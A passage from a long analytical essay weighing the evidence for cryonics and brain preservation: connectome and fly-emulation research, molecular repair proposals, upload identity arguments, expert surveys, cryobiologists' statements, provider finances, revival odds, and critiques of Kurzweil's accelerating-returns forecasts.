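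McIntyre, who developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation with Greg Fahy, thought Hendricks and Hayworth were using the word "connectome" differently. Hendricks meant a diagram in which each neuron is a dot and each connection a line. Hayworth meant everything that a researcher with complete general knowledge of neurons could infer from detailed micrographs. The diagram clearly contains too little information, and Hayworth hadn't claimed it was enough. The insulin receptor is a harder case for Hayworth because standard electron microscopy does not identify individual proteins, but a fixative might hold the receptor in place until someone had a better instrument. Hendricks therefore has a strong argument that today's brain maps are insufficient, but a much weaker argument that preserved brains are insufficient too.

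He also described the chemical details as part of the "dynamic flux of a living brain". But long-term memory cannot depend on uninterrupted activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the circulation, and patients routinely recover fully after 30 minutes without a heartbeat or detectable brain activity, according to *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. However, surgeons don't fill those brains with cryoprotectant or fixative, so storage might still destroy details that survive the operation. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) reported in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that most research places memory at the synapses, though they considered the question still open.

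### Simulated worms and flies

Eleven years after Hendricks's essay, nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Neuroscientists surveyed for *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) gave a median date of about 2045 for the first one. Hendricks recalled that some outlets had announced a "successfully uploaded" worm when researchers drove a robot with a model of its connectome, although most of the model's parameters were random.

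Work on fruit flies has gone further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model is simple, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold, timing and other properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, making the number positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits, and multiplying it by a single constant tuned by trial and error. The model still reproduced part of the fly's natural feeding behaviour. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes another model, of the visual part of the fly's brain, that accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different images.

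These results count against Hendricks's claim that a synapse on a map reveals "little or nothing" about how two neurons interact. They are less helpful for reviving a preserved person, because a model of feeding reproduces an instinct that all flies share, while revival would require researchers to recover what one individual had learned. Mineault notes that fly brains are wired very similarly from one animal to the next and that this wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex.

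Some claims made in 2026 went well beyond the evidence. In March the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model was based on Shiu's, and that Eon had not released the connection to the body, which was the new part. In its announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company said the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how much of a fly's mind the model captures.

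In September Google and its partners released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind the videos and found that most demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained too heavily on one track and made little use of what it saw.

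In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed why convincing behaviour is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated. They took a network based on a worm's connectome and trained a second network to turn its activity into leg movements for a simulated fly, which then walked. Since worms have no legs, the walking must have come from the training and not from an ability encoded in the worm's brain.

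### Repairing the original brain

Alcor's *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* replied to Hendricks that the default plan is molecular repair of the preserved brain itself. A repaired brain would run on its own cells, so the repairers would not need to simulate it or have a complete theory of how those cells compute. They would still need to know what state to restore the cells to, and much of the information that Hendricks considers lost would matter for that too.

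Clive Coen, a neuroscientist at King's College London, argued against biological revival in New Humanist's *To store, perchance to thaw* (2016). He wrote that the cryoprotectant has to reach every part of the brain, including the white matter, where fatty insulation around the nerve fibres slows it down. Because the brain has trillions of components, even a tiny failure rate means a great deal of damage. He compared the brain to a violin that looks fine but is unplayable because one seam has opened slightly. A stroke usually damages one region, and healthy regions may partly compensate, but cryonics would leave damage throughout the brain.

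Coen also saw no evidence that the around 1,500 types of protein associated with the receiving side of a synapse survive dehydration. Fixatives preserve these proteins only by permanently disabling them, so he thought it disingenuous to cite fixed brains in support of cryonics. Finally, someone would have to restart all the components at once, because a partly alive, partly dying brain would not last. Restoring the blood supply to tissue starved of oxygen injures it further. According to King's College London's *Cryonics and the brain*, Coen told the Guardian that reviving a whole body was "just ridiculous" and a whole brain "only slightly less ridiculous".

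These are strong objections to thawing a brain and restarting it with anything like present medicine. Ralph Merkle's proposal avoids some of them by repairing the brain before warming it. In *The Molecular Repair of the Brain* (1994), he described machines that would take the cold tissue apart and record the type, position and orientation of its important molecules. A computer would use this record to work out the brain's healthy state, and the machines would rebuild it in that state. No part would have to start working while its neighbours were still damaged. Coen dismissed nanotechnology as a word that proponents merely invoke, and did not discuss a scheme of this kind.

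Whether the scheme could work for a given patient depends on whether that patient has suffered information-theoretic death. Suppose that two people with different memories died and that their brains, after storage, were identical in every molecule. No technology could tell whose brain was whose, and whatever had distinguished the two people would be gone. If the brains still differed in ways that reflected the original difference, a good enough repairer could in principle work out what each had been like. By this criterion, the number of breaks matters less than whether a repairer can tell how the pieces fitted together. A repairer could match the two ends of a cut nerve fibre if they still lay side by side, just as a violin maker can see how an open seam used to fit. Synapses that have dissolved, or fragments that ice has pushed far apart, might leave nothing to match. Coen's point about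 proteins may therefore be a more serious objection than his violin comparison. If memories depend on how those proteins are arranged and dehydration scrambles them, the loss could be permanent.

Merkle thinks critics have no evidence of such a loss. He writes in Cryonics Archive that he repeatedly asked Hendricks for references supporting the phrase "abjectly false hope". Hendricks eventually sent him a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes the kind of research Hendricks was supposed to be refuting. Merkle concluded that no published article gives any technical reason to think cryonics won't work, and that the simplest explanation is that it does.

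His request was fair, because Hendricks had called revival of Alcor's frozen tissue "certainly impossible". But his conclusion does not follow, since the lack of published refutations may only reflect how few scientists study the question. Alcor says more carefully that it knows of no rigorous study showing that its procedures irreversibly destroy the information that makes someone who they are. No study shows that this information survives in a typical patient either. Another reply to Hendricks, excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *On Cryonics and Preserving the Mind* (2015), recalled that doctors ignored Ignaz Semmelweis when he told them to wash their hands. But Semmelweis could point to falling death rates on his own ward.

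Proponents differ about how hard the repair would be. Merkle writes that nanotechnology "should have no difficulty" tracing the connections in shrunken tissue, but he gives no calculation there. The research roadmap *Biostasis* (2024) predicts that reversing the damage from current cryopreservation will be "a major challenge". In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, assuming that the cryopreservation is good, the future is not dystopian, and molecular nanotechnology and the means of revival develop more or less as he expects. Most of the critics' objections are to these assumptions.

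### Could anyone build the repair machines?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, denied that anyone could build molecular assemblers, the molecule-sized building machines that Drexler had proposed. In his 2001 *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley argued that a chemical bond never involves just two atoms. The atoms around them shift as well, so an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each atom. The manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, and there isn't room for so many in a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also raised a "sticky fingers" problem, which is that an atom might bond to the manipulator carrying it and not come off.

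Drexler and several colleagues, including Merkle, replied that an assembler doesn't need such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, join molecules at particular places without gripping every atom. In Drexler's scheme, a stiff arm would carry a reactive molecule on its tip and press it against a chosen spot. The reaction would determine how the surrounding atoms moved. The molecule would leave the tip if the designer had chosen a reaction in which it binds more strongly to the target than to the tip.

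Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now focused on the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes need water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could not make the many materials that water would spoil. He added that without something like an enzyme to steer the atoms, pressing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler replied that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. They would control reactions by positioning each reactive molecule so that it met only its target.

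Smalley's "fingers" argument refuted a design that Drexler had not proposed. His later objection was better, because Drexler had not demonstrated a set of reactions large and reliable enough to build a complex machine. Simple cases do work, as Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee showed in 1999 when they used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. But a 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the speed or the error rates that such systems might achieve. The dispute therefore did not settle whether assemblers are possible.

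Brain repair also differs from the manufacturing that Smalley and Drexler were mostly discussing. Smalley's point about water is less of an obstacle here, because cells already make proteins and membranes in water. But enzymes don't work in tissue at −130 °C, where Merkle's machines would have to begin. The machines would also have to recognise and handle a huge variety of damaged molecules, which is much harder than repeating a few reactions to build a regular crystal.

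### Would an upload be the same person?

Alcor says that repairing the original brain raises no philosophical questions about copies. This is true of repairs made in place. It is less clearly true of Merkle's scheme, which takes the brain apart and rebuilds it from a record. That is rather like making a copy, especially if the machines use new molecules.

Hendricks thought that an upload would be a new person who resembles the original. Hayworth called this a "philosophical trap" and compared it to worrying whether the data on a new laptop are really the same data. He asked Hendricks to imagine that he and an exact copy of himself wake in identical rooms, and that someone blows up one room at random. Hayworth saw no reason to care which one dies, because the two are physically alike. Hendricks agreed that neither would be more real, but replied that each would still rather not be in the room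 that explodes. The thought experiment shows that the original has no special physical status, but not that a person who dies survives because their copy does.

In *Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers set out arguments for and against the view that an upload would be the same person as the original. For the pessimistic argument, suppose that a scanner produces an upload without harming the brain. The original person still exists, so the upload must be someone else. The upload would have been exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain, and it is hard to see how killing the original could turn someone else into him. For the optimistic argument, suppose that surgeons replace 1% of a working brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems wrong to say that the person dies in any particular month, so the same person should be there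 after 100 months. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest form of uploading and is much less sure about the destructive kind. Gradual replacement requires a working brain, which a cryonically preserved person does not have, and present methods of mapping a connectome destroy the brain by cutting it into thin slices.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and biologist, replied in the same book with the chapter *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis*. He doubted that an upload would be conscious. He argued that consciousness may depend on particular biological materials, as photosynthesis does, and that a computer simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. Even if the upload were conscious, he would regard it as a copy, so a person who underwent destructive uploading would die.

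Chalmers argues against the biological view. If consciousness faded as surgeons replaced the neurons, while behaviour stayed the same, the patient would keep insisting that colours looked vivid when he could hardly see them. Chalmers finds it implausible that a clear-thinking person could be so wrong about his own experience. Pigliucci's analogy works only if consciousness is more like sugar than like a sum, which is the same on any machine that adds correctly. No experiment can currently settle which it is, and better preservation would not help. A cryonicist who hopes the preserved brain itself will be repaired can accept everything Pigliucci says.

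### What neuroscientists and physicians expect

Two surveys have asked experts about preserved brains. The same three researchers ran both, and all three have a stake in the subject. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*, and Andrew McKenzie was the lead author of an article presenting brain preservation as a possible bridge to future medicine.

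For the 2025 survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed two groups of neuroscientists and offered to pay them. Thirty-three researchers who study the physical traces of memory replied (12.1% of those contacted), as did 279 people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference (7.3%). Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not particularly attract cryonics enthusiasts.

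About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of synapses. The researchers asked them to imagine an animal's brain successfully preserved by the aldehyde-stabilised method. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people held a view near the median. Specialists in memory traces gave a median of 30%, against 50% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

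Respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation built from a preserved brain could, in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40% if researchers had recorded brain cells only in other members of the species, and 62% if they had recorded them in the same animal while it was alive. Many neuroscientists evidently share some of Hendricks's doubt about what structure alone can reveal.

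The physician survey took place in October 2025 on Sermo, an online platform for doctors. Its 334 respondents were 150 primary care physicians, paid $28 each, and 184 other specialists, paid $43 each. This invitation did mention preservation after death, so interest in the subject may have affected who took part. The median estimate of 25.5%, reported earlier, was for a very favourable scenario described in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. In this scenario, a team preserves a patient within minutes of cardiac arrest, and biopsies then show that the brain is intact down to the synapses, including the distribution of key molecules. The physicians estimated only the chance that a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality remains, so that revival "may be technologically possible" some day, and not the chance that anyone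 will be revived.

The paper compares this figure with the 22.0% of patients who reach hospital alive after resuscitation for an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest. It states that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the comparison is still misleading because the survival rate is based on actual patients, while the other figure is a guess about something nobody has done. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates (ρ = 0.26, a weak correlation). They may have learned something encouraging, or read about preservation because they were already interested.

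Zeleznikow-Johnston has also summarised the neuroscientists' answers more favourably than the questions justify. In Preserving Hope's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* he writes that the typical respondent saw a 40% probability that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and "could eventually be uploaded". The questions were about decoding "at least some" memories and about what could be done in theory. They also assumed that a laboratory animal's brain had been successfully fixed, whereas Alcor's usual method uses no fixative and begins after its patients have died.

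## Is cryonics unscientific, and is it wrong to sell it?

The physicians and neuroscientists in those surveys disagreed about the odds. The Society for Cryobiology has officially avoided estimating them and objects that cryonics is not science.

Cryobiologists became hostile to cryonics over time. Mike Darwin (1991), in *Cold War*, recounts that Arthur Rowe, who later made the hamburger comparison, gave friendly technical advice by telephone when the Cryonics Society of New York froze its first patient in 1968. Darwin admits that he writes as a "general" on the cryonicists' side, so his account of the later quarrel needs some caution, but he quotes from letters. In a 1978 letter, the cryobiologist Harold Meryman called the goal of freezing people "deeply disturbing" and feared that success would do society more harm than good, which would be a reason to oppose cryonics even if it works.

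### What the cryobiologists voted for

In September 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a bylaw that let two-thirds of its governors refuse, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct they judged harmful to it. The bylaw expressly covered people who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation", but did not require the governors to exclude them. Only 46% of about 395 members voted, and 92% of those were in favour, so roughly 170 people approved it. The clause was still in the Society's *Bylaws* (1995).

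The members also approved a policy statement calling the storage of a body for possible revival "an act of faith, not science". In *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, the blogger Paul Crowley reproduces earlier, much harsher drafts from Alcor's website. In one attributed to Meryman, the prospects of revival "are zero" and freezing people for money is closer to fraud than to faith. David Pegg, another cryobiologist, suggested "infinitesimally low" instead of zero. After Darwin threatened to sue over the accusation of fraud, the Society settled on a milder text with no estimate of the odds. Crowley later wrongly quoted Pegg's phrase as the Society's official judgement.

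The Society removed the words about freezing the dead in December 2017. R. Michael Perry of Alcor reported in Cryonics (2018) that it kept its general power to exclude people who misrepresent cryobiology. In September 2018 it adopted a new statement that preserving a body or brain for revival is "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and outside the Society's purview. "Speculation or hope" is slightly softer than the earlier "faith". The members also state that nobody yet knows how to revive a whole mammal after cryopreservation, and proponents accept this.

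### "Not science", "pseudoscience" and "will not work"

The Society is right that cryonics is not science. Nobody can learn from a stored body whether revival works until someone tries to revive it. A provider can learn something about preservation by examining stored tissue, as Greg Fahy's team did with samples from L. Stephen Coles's brain, but customers do not pay to take part in an experiment. Burial and a surgeon's last-resort operation are not science either, so describing cryonics this way does not show that it is unreasonable.

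To call something "pseudoscience" is to accuse people of presenting it as science while ignoring scientific standards. David Gerard, a sceptic who worked on RationalWiki's article about cryonics, argued that the threat to sue was a sign of pseudoscience. Crowley replied that hardly any business would tolerate a scientific body calling it a fraud, and Gerard removed the argument from the article. The charge is stronger against particular claims, such as Ralph Merkle's assurance in 2001 that Alcor was effectively eliminating ice. In contrast, Alcor's *Scientists’ Cryonics FAQ* admits that there is "no definitive proof" that cryonics preserves memory or identity.

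Meryman and Pegg predicted in their drafts that cryonics will not work, but the Society left that prediction out of both statements it adopted. The statements are therefore not expert testimony that revival is impossible, because the members did not vote for that claim.

### Can anyone test it?

Critics complain that cryonics is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. If nobody has revived a stored person by 2126, a cryonicist can say that the technology will arrive by 2226. Alcor replies that cryonics is "a technological proposition, not a new natural phenomenon", and that scientists can examine it with what they already know, much as theorists showed that spaceflight was possible decades before it happened.

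Some steps in cryonics are testable. A CT scan can show whether ice has formed in a patient's brain, and a microscope can show whether synapses survive. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco tested memory in 2015. They exposed roundworms to an odour that the worms learn to recognise, then vitrified or slowly froze them, and reported that the revived worms still remembered it. Cryonics could have failed this test, although preserving an animal a millimetre long avoids most of the problems of preserving a human brain. The comparison with spaceflight is weaker. Early rocket theorists had equations for how much fuel a journey would take, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much brain structure a memory needs.

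In *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics*, Crowley wrote that the practice would end "at a stroke" if neuroscientists learned how the brain stores memories and found that freezing always destroys the record. This could happen, but without a complete theory of memory, experiments can support cryonics more easily than they can refute it, because proving information-theoretic death means showing that no possible technology could recover the information in the brain. Suppose that researchers trained two groups of animals differently, preserved their brains, and asked colleagues to sort the brains by training without being told which was which. Success would be strong evidence that preservation keeps memories, but failure might only mean that the colleagues needed better instruments.

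A proponent can also protect the theory by adjusting which features of the brain count as essential. One of Crowley's critics, a blogger who signed as CP, noticed this in a well-known technical roadmap for brain emulation, whose author judged the features that a scanner would struggle to detect unlikely to matter. Some cryonicists would preserve everyone whose brain has not been completely destroyed, however bad the damage looks. Alcor concedes that this position is "hard to falsify" and treats it as a matter of ethics.

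Alcor and its critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Alcor argues that it falls on anyone who contradicts well-established theory, and that cryonics contradicts none. Crowley similarly argued that cryonics is emotionally extraordinary but not scientifically extraordinary, so it doesn't need extraordinary evidence. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that revival would break the laws of physics, but consistency with those laws is a very weak standard. They also permit a cure for every cancer, and a company selling one would still have to show that it worked.

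Whoever makes a definite claim should bear the burden of proof. Kenneth Storey needed evidence that revival is impossible, just as Merkle needs evidence that it is likely. Someone who only doubts that revival will work has nothing to prove. Alcor adds that when a dying patient asks for cryopreservation, the burden shifts to those who would refuse. That is a reasonable rule about what patients may choose, but it does not entitle providers to promise results.

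### Crowley's search for a detailed critic

Crowley, who blogs as ciphergoth, spent part of 2010 looking for a detailed technical case against cryonics. He was surprised to find almost nothing, since sceptics had written volumes against homeopathy. He emailed the critics he could identify. Michael Shermer recommended three authors, all of whom thought cryonics technically plausible. John Bischof, whose group later vitrified and transplanted rat kidneys, told him that cryobiologists consider cryonics a "faith based approach". When Crowley pressed him, Bischof said that the important question was whether tissue was alive or dead when it was frozen, and that he could not clarify this further. Stephen Barrett of QuackWatch, whose page on cryonics relied on Shermer's comparison with frozen strawberries, eventually asked Crowley to stop pestering him.

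The best criticism came in the blog comments under Crowley (2010), *More on anti-cryonics writing*, where CP attacked the rabbit kidney experiments that proponents often cite. CP objected that the samples were tiny, that one animal had survived while several had not, and that the researchers stood to gain commercially. Brian Wowk of 21st Century Medicine, which ran the experiments and developed Alcor's cryoprotectant, replied that his colleagues had repeatedly recovered kidneys after cooling them to −45 °C, with eight in the key group. But he conceded a lot, agreeing that the one long-term survivor after full vitrification was "anecdotal" and writing that such experiments "say almost nothing" about whole human brains and that repair would take centuries.

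In December 2010 two students at Roskilde University in Denmark, Evelina Martinenaite and Juliette Tavenier, wrote a 57-page report on cryonics as a third-semester project. They accepted that vitrification avoids the damage from freezing, but pointed out that cryoprotectants are toxic and that no one had successfully vitrified and thawed anything larger than a kidney. They concluded that current technology could not preserve a whole human body without severe damage. Crowley called this by far the most serious critique ever written. He objected that cryonicists already agree about the damage, and that the students had neither asked whether it erases the information that makes up a person nor discussed repair by nanotechnology or by scanning.

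Oddly, the fullest critique after more than forty years of cryonics came from undergraduates. Many experts who dismissed cryonics in the press were therefore giving a general judgement without a published analysis behind it, though that judgement may still be sound. A commenter on Crowley's letter suggested that scientists have less reason to debunk cryonics than homeopathy, which can lead living patients to refuse real treatment, because cryonics customers are already beyond help. A scientist who debunks cryonics saves a few people some money and probably gains nothing professionally. The literature was also slightly larger than it looked. Merkle told Crowley about an exchange with Pegg that *Cryonics* magazine had printed in 1993, and critics such as Michael Hendricks and Clive Coen have written more since.

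The *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics*, which has 78 signatories, calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor" with a credible chance of success under the best achievable conditions. Few of the signatories study how cold affects tissue, and several have worked for cryonics companies. Kenneth Hayworth signed in 2010, five years before his attack on Alcor. The two positions are consistent because the letter endorses no particular provider, but this also means that customers can learn little from a signature about what is actually on sale.

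### False hope, heirs and failed storage

Hendricks's accusation that the companies were selling "abjectly false hope" repeated an old complaint. James Southard, then vice-president of the Society for Cryobiology, told a television audience in 1989 that cryonics offered "false promises" and that the money should go to medical problems instead. Proponents answer that adults may spend their own money on a long shot. The Society itself has always described what happens to a person's remains as a personal choice. But consent answers the charge of false hope only if customers know roughly how unlikely cryonics is to work.

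A customer also has to trust that someone will keep the tank cold for decades. The worst known failure happened in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, in the 1970s. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, kept bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery there. The money ran out and the bodies thawed, while some relatives still believed they were frozen. Families later sued him and won. When Nelson's own body was stored at the Cryonics Institute, the editors of Cryonics asked whether he had been a "naive cryonics pioneer or aggrandizing fraudster".

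Today's providers collect the money in advance, which removes the main cause of that failure but not the financial risk. Max More, then Alcor's president, disclosed in the same magazine that in April 2012 the arrangements of 581 members fell short of Alcor's current minimum by a total of $28.7 million, or about $49,000 each. If they had all needed preservation at once, he wrote, Alcor "would cease to exist". By June 2018 the shortfall had fallen to $8.4 million across 195 members. The disclosure is to Alcor's credit, but the figures also mean that a customer who signs up at 30 must keep raising the payment for life. The minimum for a whole body doubled between 1982 and 2010, although general prices rose faster.

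Most of the money would otherwise go to heirs, who have not consented to the arrangement. Merkle advises wealthy members to leave their relatives a significant share, because relatives who receive nothing have nothing to lose by going to court. He also recommends keeping hostile relatives away from the sickbed. This advice may help members get preserved, but it hardly answers the ethical complaint. That complaint is serious when a customer leaves dependent children short of money, but much weaker when the heirs are financially comfortable adults, who generally have no right to money the dead person preferred to spend.

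### MIT's break with Nectome

Nectome's proposed procedure would kill the customer, which is a graver worry than wasted money. By April 2018 the company had collected more than $200,000 in deposits, according to Fortune, and held a federal grant of nearly $1 million. Part of the grant paid for work by Edward Boyden's group at MIT, which was combining Nectome's chemistry with its own method for imaging mouse brains. Sten Linnarsson, a neuroscientist at the Karolinska Institute, objected that MIT was lending the company credibility. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *MIT Media Lab halts relationship with startup Nectome over storing their brains* (2018), he warned that this made it more likely that "some people actually kill themselves to donate their brains".

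MIT Media Lab said it ended the contract because of the science behind Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements. It said nobody knows which molecules a method must preserve to keep a memory, so nobody can say whether any method preserves enough. It also said nobody knows how to tell whether a simulated brain is conscious. MIT was therefore calling Nectome's product untested, while Linnarsson said uploading "can't happen".

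Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre told Live Science that the company had not embalmed a living animal or human and did not plan to. But the method he used at his previous employer began with a live rabbit, and Nectome has since adapted it for physician-assisted death. The usual defence of cryonics, that the customer has nothing left to lose, is weaker for this procedure. A patient about to have a lawful assisted death gives up very little, but someone who chooses to die months earlier because of a promised upload gives up those months for a chance that nobody can estimate.

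### Would anyone bother?

Even a perfectly preserved person can be revived only if someone in the future wants to do it. Bram Cohen, commenting on Crowley's letter, imagined waking up slightly brain-damaged as a pet of vastly superior beings, long after everyone he knew had died. He thought people were more likely to use an old brain as cannon fodder in a computer game than to give it a happy second life. Another commenter, Luke Parrish, answered that immigrants from poor countries may struggle in rich ones but would not be better off dead.

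Alcor's answer is to set aside money for revival. In 2018 it set aside $115,000 for each whole-body patient. By More's calculation, this would grow to about $2.2 million in a century, at 2018 prices, if it earned 3% a year above inflation. The calculation assumes a hundred years of steady returns and honest trustees. The money gives somebody a reason to attempt revival, but it does not guarantee that they will treat the revived person well.

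### What a small chance is worth

Moen (2015) argues in *The case for cryonics* that there is "a small, yet non-negligible, chance" that cryonics is technically feasible. Merkle argues for taking such a chance by imagining a trial in which the control group is buried or cremated and the other group is cryopreserved. Everyone in the control group will die, but some people in the other group may live. This argument can succeed even if the chance is low, but whether it does depends heavily on how low.

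Revival needs a prompt team, thorough perfusion, a preserved structure that still holds the person's memories, a provider that stays solvent, a repair technology and someone willing to use it. If each of these six has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Reasonable people could hold either view of the individual steps, so their estimates of the overall chance could differ more than thirtyfold.

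Alcor charges about $80,000 to preserve a head, excluding dues. At that price, a 53% chance of revival is worth buying for anyone who values revival at more than about $150,000. If the chance is 1.6%, the threshold rises to about $5.1 million. Many people would value decades of extra life at more than that, so critics cannot refute the argument just by showing that the odds are poor. But if revival is worth an unlimited amount, any chance of it justifies any price, and the same reasoning would justify paying for mummification. The customer needs some evidence for the probability, and must also allow for the chance of waking into a life not worth having.

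Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make the odds look too low, unless each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. As Merkle points out, a provider cannot survive unless civilisation does, and if the provider survives, the resources for revival probably exist too. A critic who gives each of the three a 50% chance and multiplies them gets 12.5%. But if the provider's survival guarantees that civilisation survives and makes the resources 90% likely, the correct answer is 45%.

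Merkle reaches his estimate of 85% or more by assuming good preservation, successful nanotechnology and no dystopia, which covers most of the difficult steps. He quantifies only the risk of dementia. He puts the chance of developing it before death at between 10% and 30%, guesses that half of those cases destroy the memories themselves, and arrives at a risk of about 10%, which leaves about five percentage points for all other risks.

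Merkle's 85% depends on three assumptions. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the figure falls to 62%. If each has an even chance, it falls to about 11%. Merkle states the assumptions openly, but a customer who hears only "85%" will badly misunderstand the offer. A provider that wants to rely on consent should quote the conditions along with the number.

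## Are forecasts of accelerating technology sound?

Ralph Merkle gives cryonics an 85% chance of working, assuming that molecular nanotechnology will develop roughly as he expects. The best-known reason to expect such technologies within decades is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. His critics question whether the law holds, whether it applies outside computing, and whether anyone can use it to predict when a technology will arrive.

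### From a trend to a date

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He adds that success attracts more money, so the growth rate itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit. Engineers then switch to a new method, a change he calls a paradigm shift, and growth continues.

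He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total is close to this if the first decade brings 20 years of progress and each later decade brings twice as much as the one before (20 + 40 + … + 10,240 = 20,460). If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The larger problem is that there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress".

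Computing does have units. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this curve:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He then estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The curve reaches that number late in 2023, the year he gave for when $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing. The same sum would buy the capacity of all human brains around 2049. These dates depend far more on whether the curve continues than on the estimate for the brain. If a brain needs 1,000 times as much computation as he thought, the first date is only about eight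 and a half years later.

Kurzweil supports the curve with a simple model in which computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the exponent itself grows exponentially. His equations imply this, but the exponent in his printed solution wrongly grows only with the square of time. The error doesn't affect his dates, which come from the fitted curve. A more serious weakness is his assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know.

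He accepted that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He proposed basing the software on the design of the brain, and expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside by about 2030. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his later forecasts that an AI will do "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The computing curve gives a date for cheap hardware, but not for when the software will be ready or when a merger will be medically possible.

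The word "singularity" also overstates the growth that Kurzweil forecasts. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that the mathematical term applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. Kurzweil concedes that his growth rates stay finite and would only look infinite to people today.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the simplest kind, the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to the amount already reached and to the amount still to come. It starts out like an exponential and then flattens. The two formulas are:

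logistic: L(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

exponential: E(t) = M × e^(r(t − t₀))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the logistic curve reaches half the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate. Dividing the first formula by the second gives L/E = 1 − L/M. The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower.

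Suppose that the ceiling is 100 and that the quantity at first doubles every two years.

| Years before or after reaching 10% of the ceiling | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −6.9 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 3.2 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 6.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 12.7 | 90 | 900 |

A forecaster at year 0 whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell whether the data follow the exponential curve or the one with a ceiling. If they follow the one with a ceiling, the exponential forecast would be ten times too high less than 13 years later. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about the distant future, but a forecaster also cannot tell from early data where the ceiling is.

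Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential, the point where it seems to shoot upwards. Modis points out that a true exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. He therefore redefines the knee as the point where growth begins to affect society seriously. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) he puts this point between 10% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for growth of only seven to ten times. He derives the upper limit from the formulas. At 13% the exponential is already 15% above the logistic, and people should notice the difference. For the lower limit he relies partly on an analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can easily destroy until they reach a tenth of their final height. But the analogy gives no reason to think that a technology couldn't transform society at 1% of its ceiling.

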